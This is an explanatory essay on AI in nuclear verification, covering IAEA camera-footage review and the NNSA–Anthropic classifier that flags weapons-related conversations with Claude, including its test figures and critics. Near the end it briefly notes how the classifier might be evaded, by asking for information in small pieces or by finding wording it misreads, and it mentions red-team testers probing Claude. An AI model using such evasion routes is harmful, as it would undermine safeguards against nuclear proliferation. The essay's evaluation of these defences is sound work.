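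The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a workshop in January 2025, explains that AI already helps its staff review camera footage and find relevant open-source information. Reviewing footage is a good use of AI because there is so much of it and nearly all of it shows nothing of interest. If each of the agency's 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 74 million pictures a year. A program that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would give the staff about 20 false flags a day, which a few people could handle.

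Missed events are the greater danger, because no one looks at pictures the program has passed. Staff should therefore review a random sample of those pictures and also add staged events to test the program, since a random sample alone would rarely include a real diversion.

The workshop report also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is partly because language models sometimes invent plausible answers, which the report treats as a lasting feature of the technology. It suggests smaller, more transparent models for many tasks, and systems that cite the documents behind an answer.

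The reason is also political, because a government accused of hiding material will contest the IAEA's evidence before the agency's Board of Governors. A high score from a model would persuade nobody there, so an inspector has to be able to point to a broken seal, a sample or a picture.

AI can still lead the inspector to that evidence. A program that flags a picture of a moving container is acceptable even if nobody fully understands how it works, because people can check the picture themselves. A program that combined trade records, satellite images and news reports to conclude that a state was probably cheating would be much harder to check. It might be right, but the agency should treat its output only as a reason to investigate, never as a finding.

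### A classifier for nuclear questions

Language models might reveal secret knowledge about nuclear weapons or help someone work it out. An AI company cannot easily test for this by itself, because US law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret even if someone outside the government produced it. Most of the company's staff are not allowed to see the correct answers, so they cannot tell whether a model's reply is harmful or just wrong.

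The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US warheads, has knowledge of nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used one of the most advanced models in a top-secret environment.

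The two organisations then built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

1. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It wrote the list in a form that it could legally share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
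3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through it. Real conversations would have exposed users' private data to the government.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but later corrected this.

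The test produced no false alarms, but it probably included too few harmless prompts to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, harmful prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the final test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. As with failure-free trials in certification, 80 correct results in a row show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 4% (3 ÷ 80).

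Even a false-positive rate of 1% would matter in real use, because harmful conversations are so rare that most flags would be false, as with missile warnings.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A further step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. That is encouraging, but professional testers may not write like a spy who asks for one small piece of information at a time. The 5.2% also does not apply to a user who searches for wording that the classifier misreads.

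Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier protects anything. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she calls the company's promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never learned nuclear secrets. She is right that a model cannot repeat a secret it has never encountered, but it might still combine public facts in a way that helps someone build a weapon, which the NNSA could test for. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the evidence is classified.

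The classifier covers only Claude, although Anthropic offered to share the method with other companies. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without such a filter. The partnership depends on good relations with the government. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology in March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

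The Frontier Model Forum argues that the main obstacle to making a bomb is getting the material, not the knowledge, and that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may therefore matter more than restricting what models can do. AI companies have an interest in that conclusion, since it leaves most of the work to others. It is still persuasive, because guarding the material well protects it from thieves whichever model they use. The companies could help by letting plant operators and regulators use their strongest models, under supervision, to search public records for details that sites should not have published.
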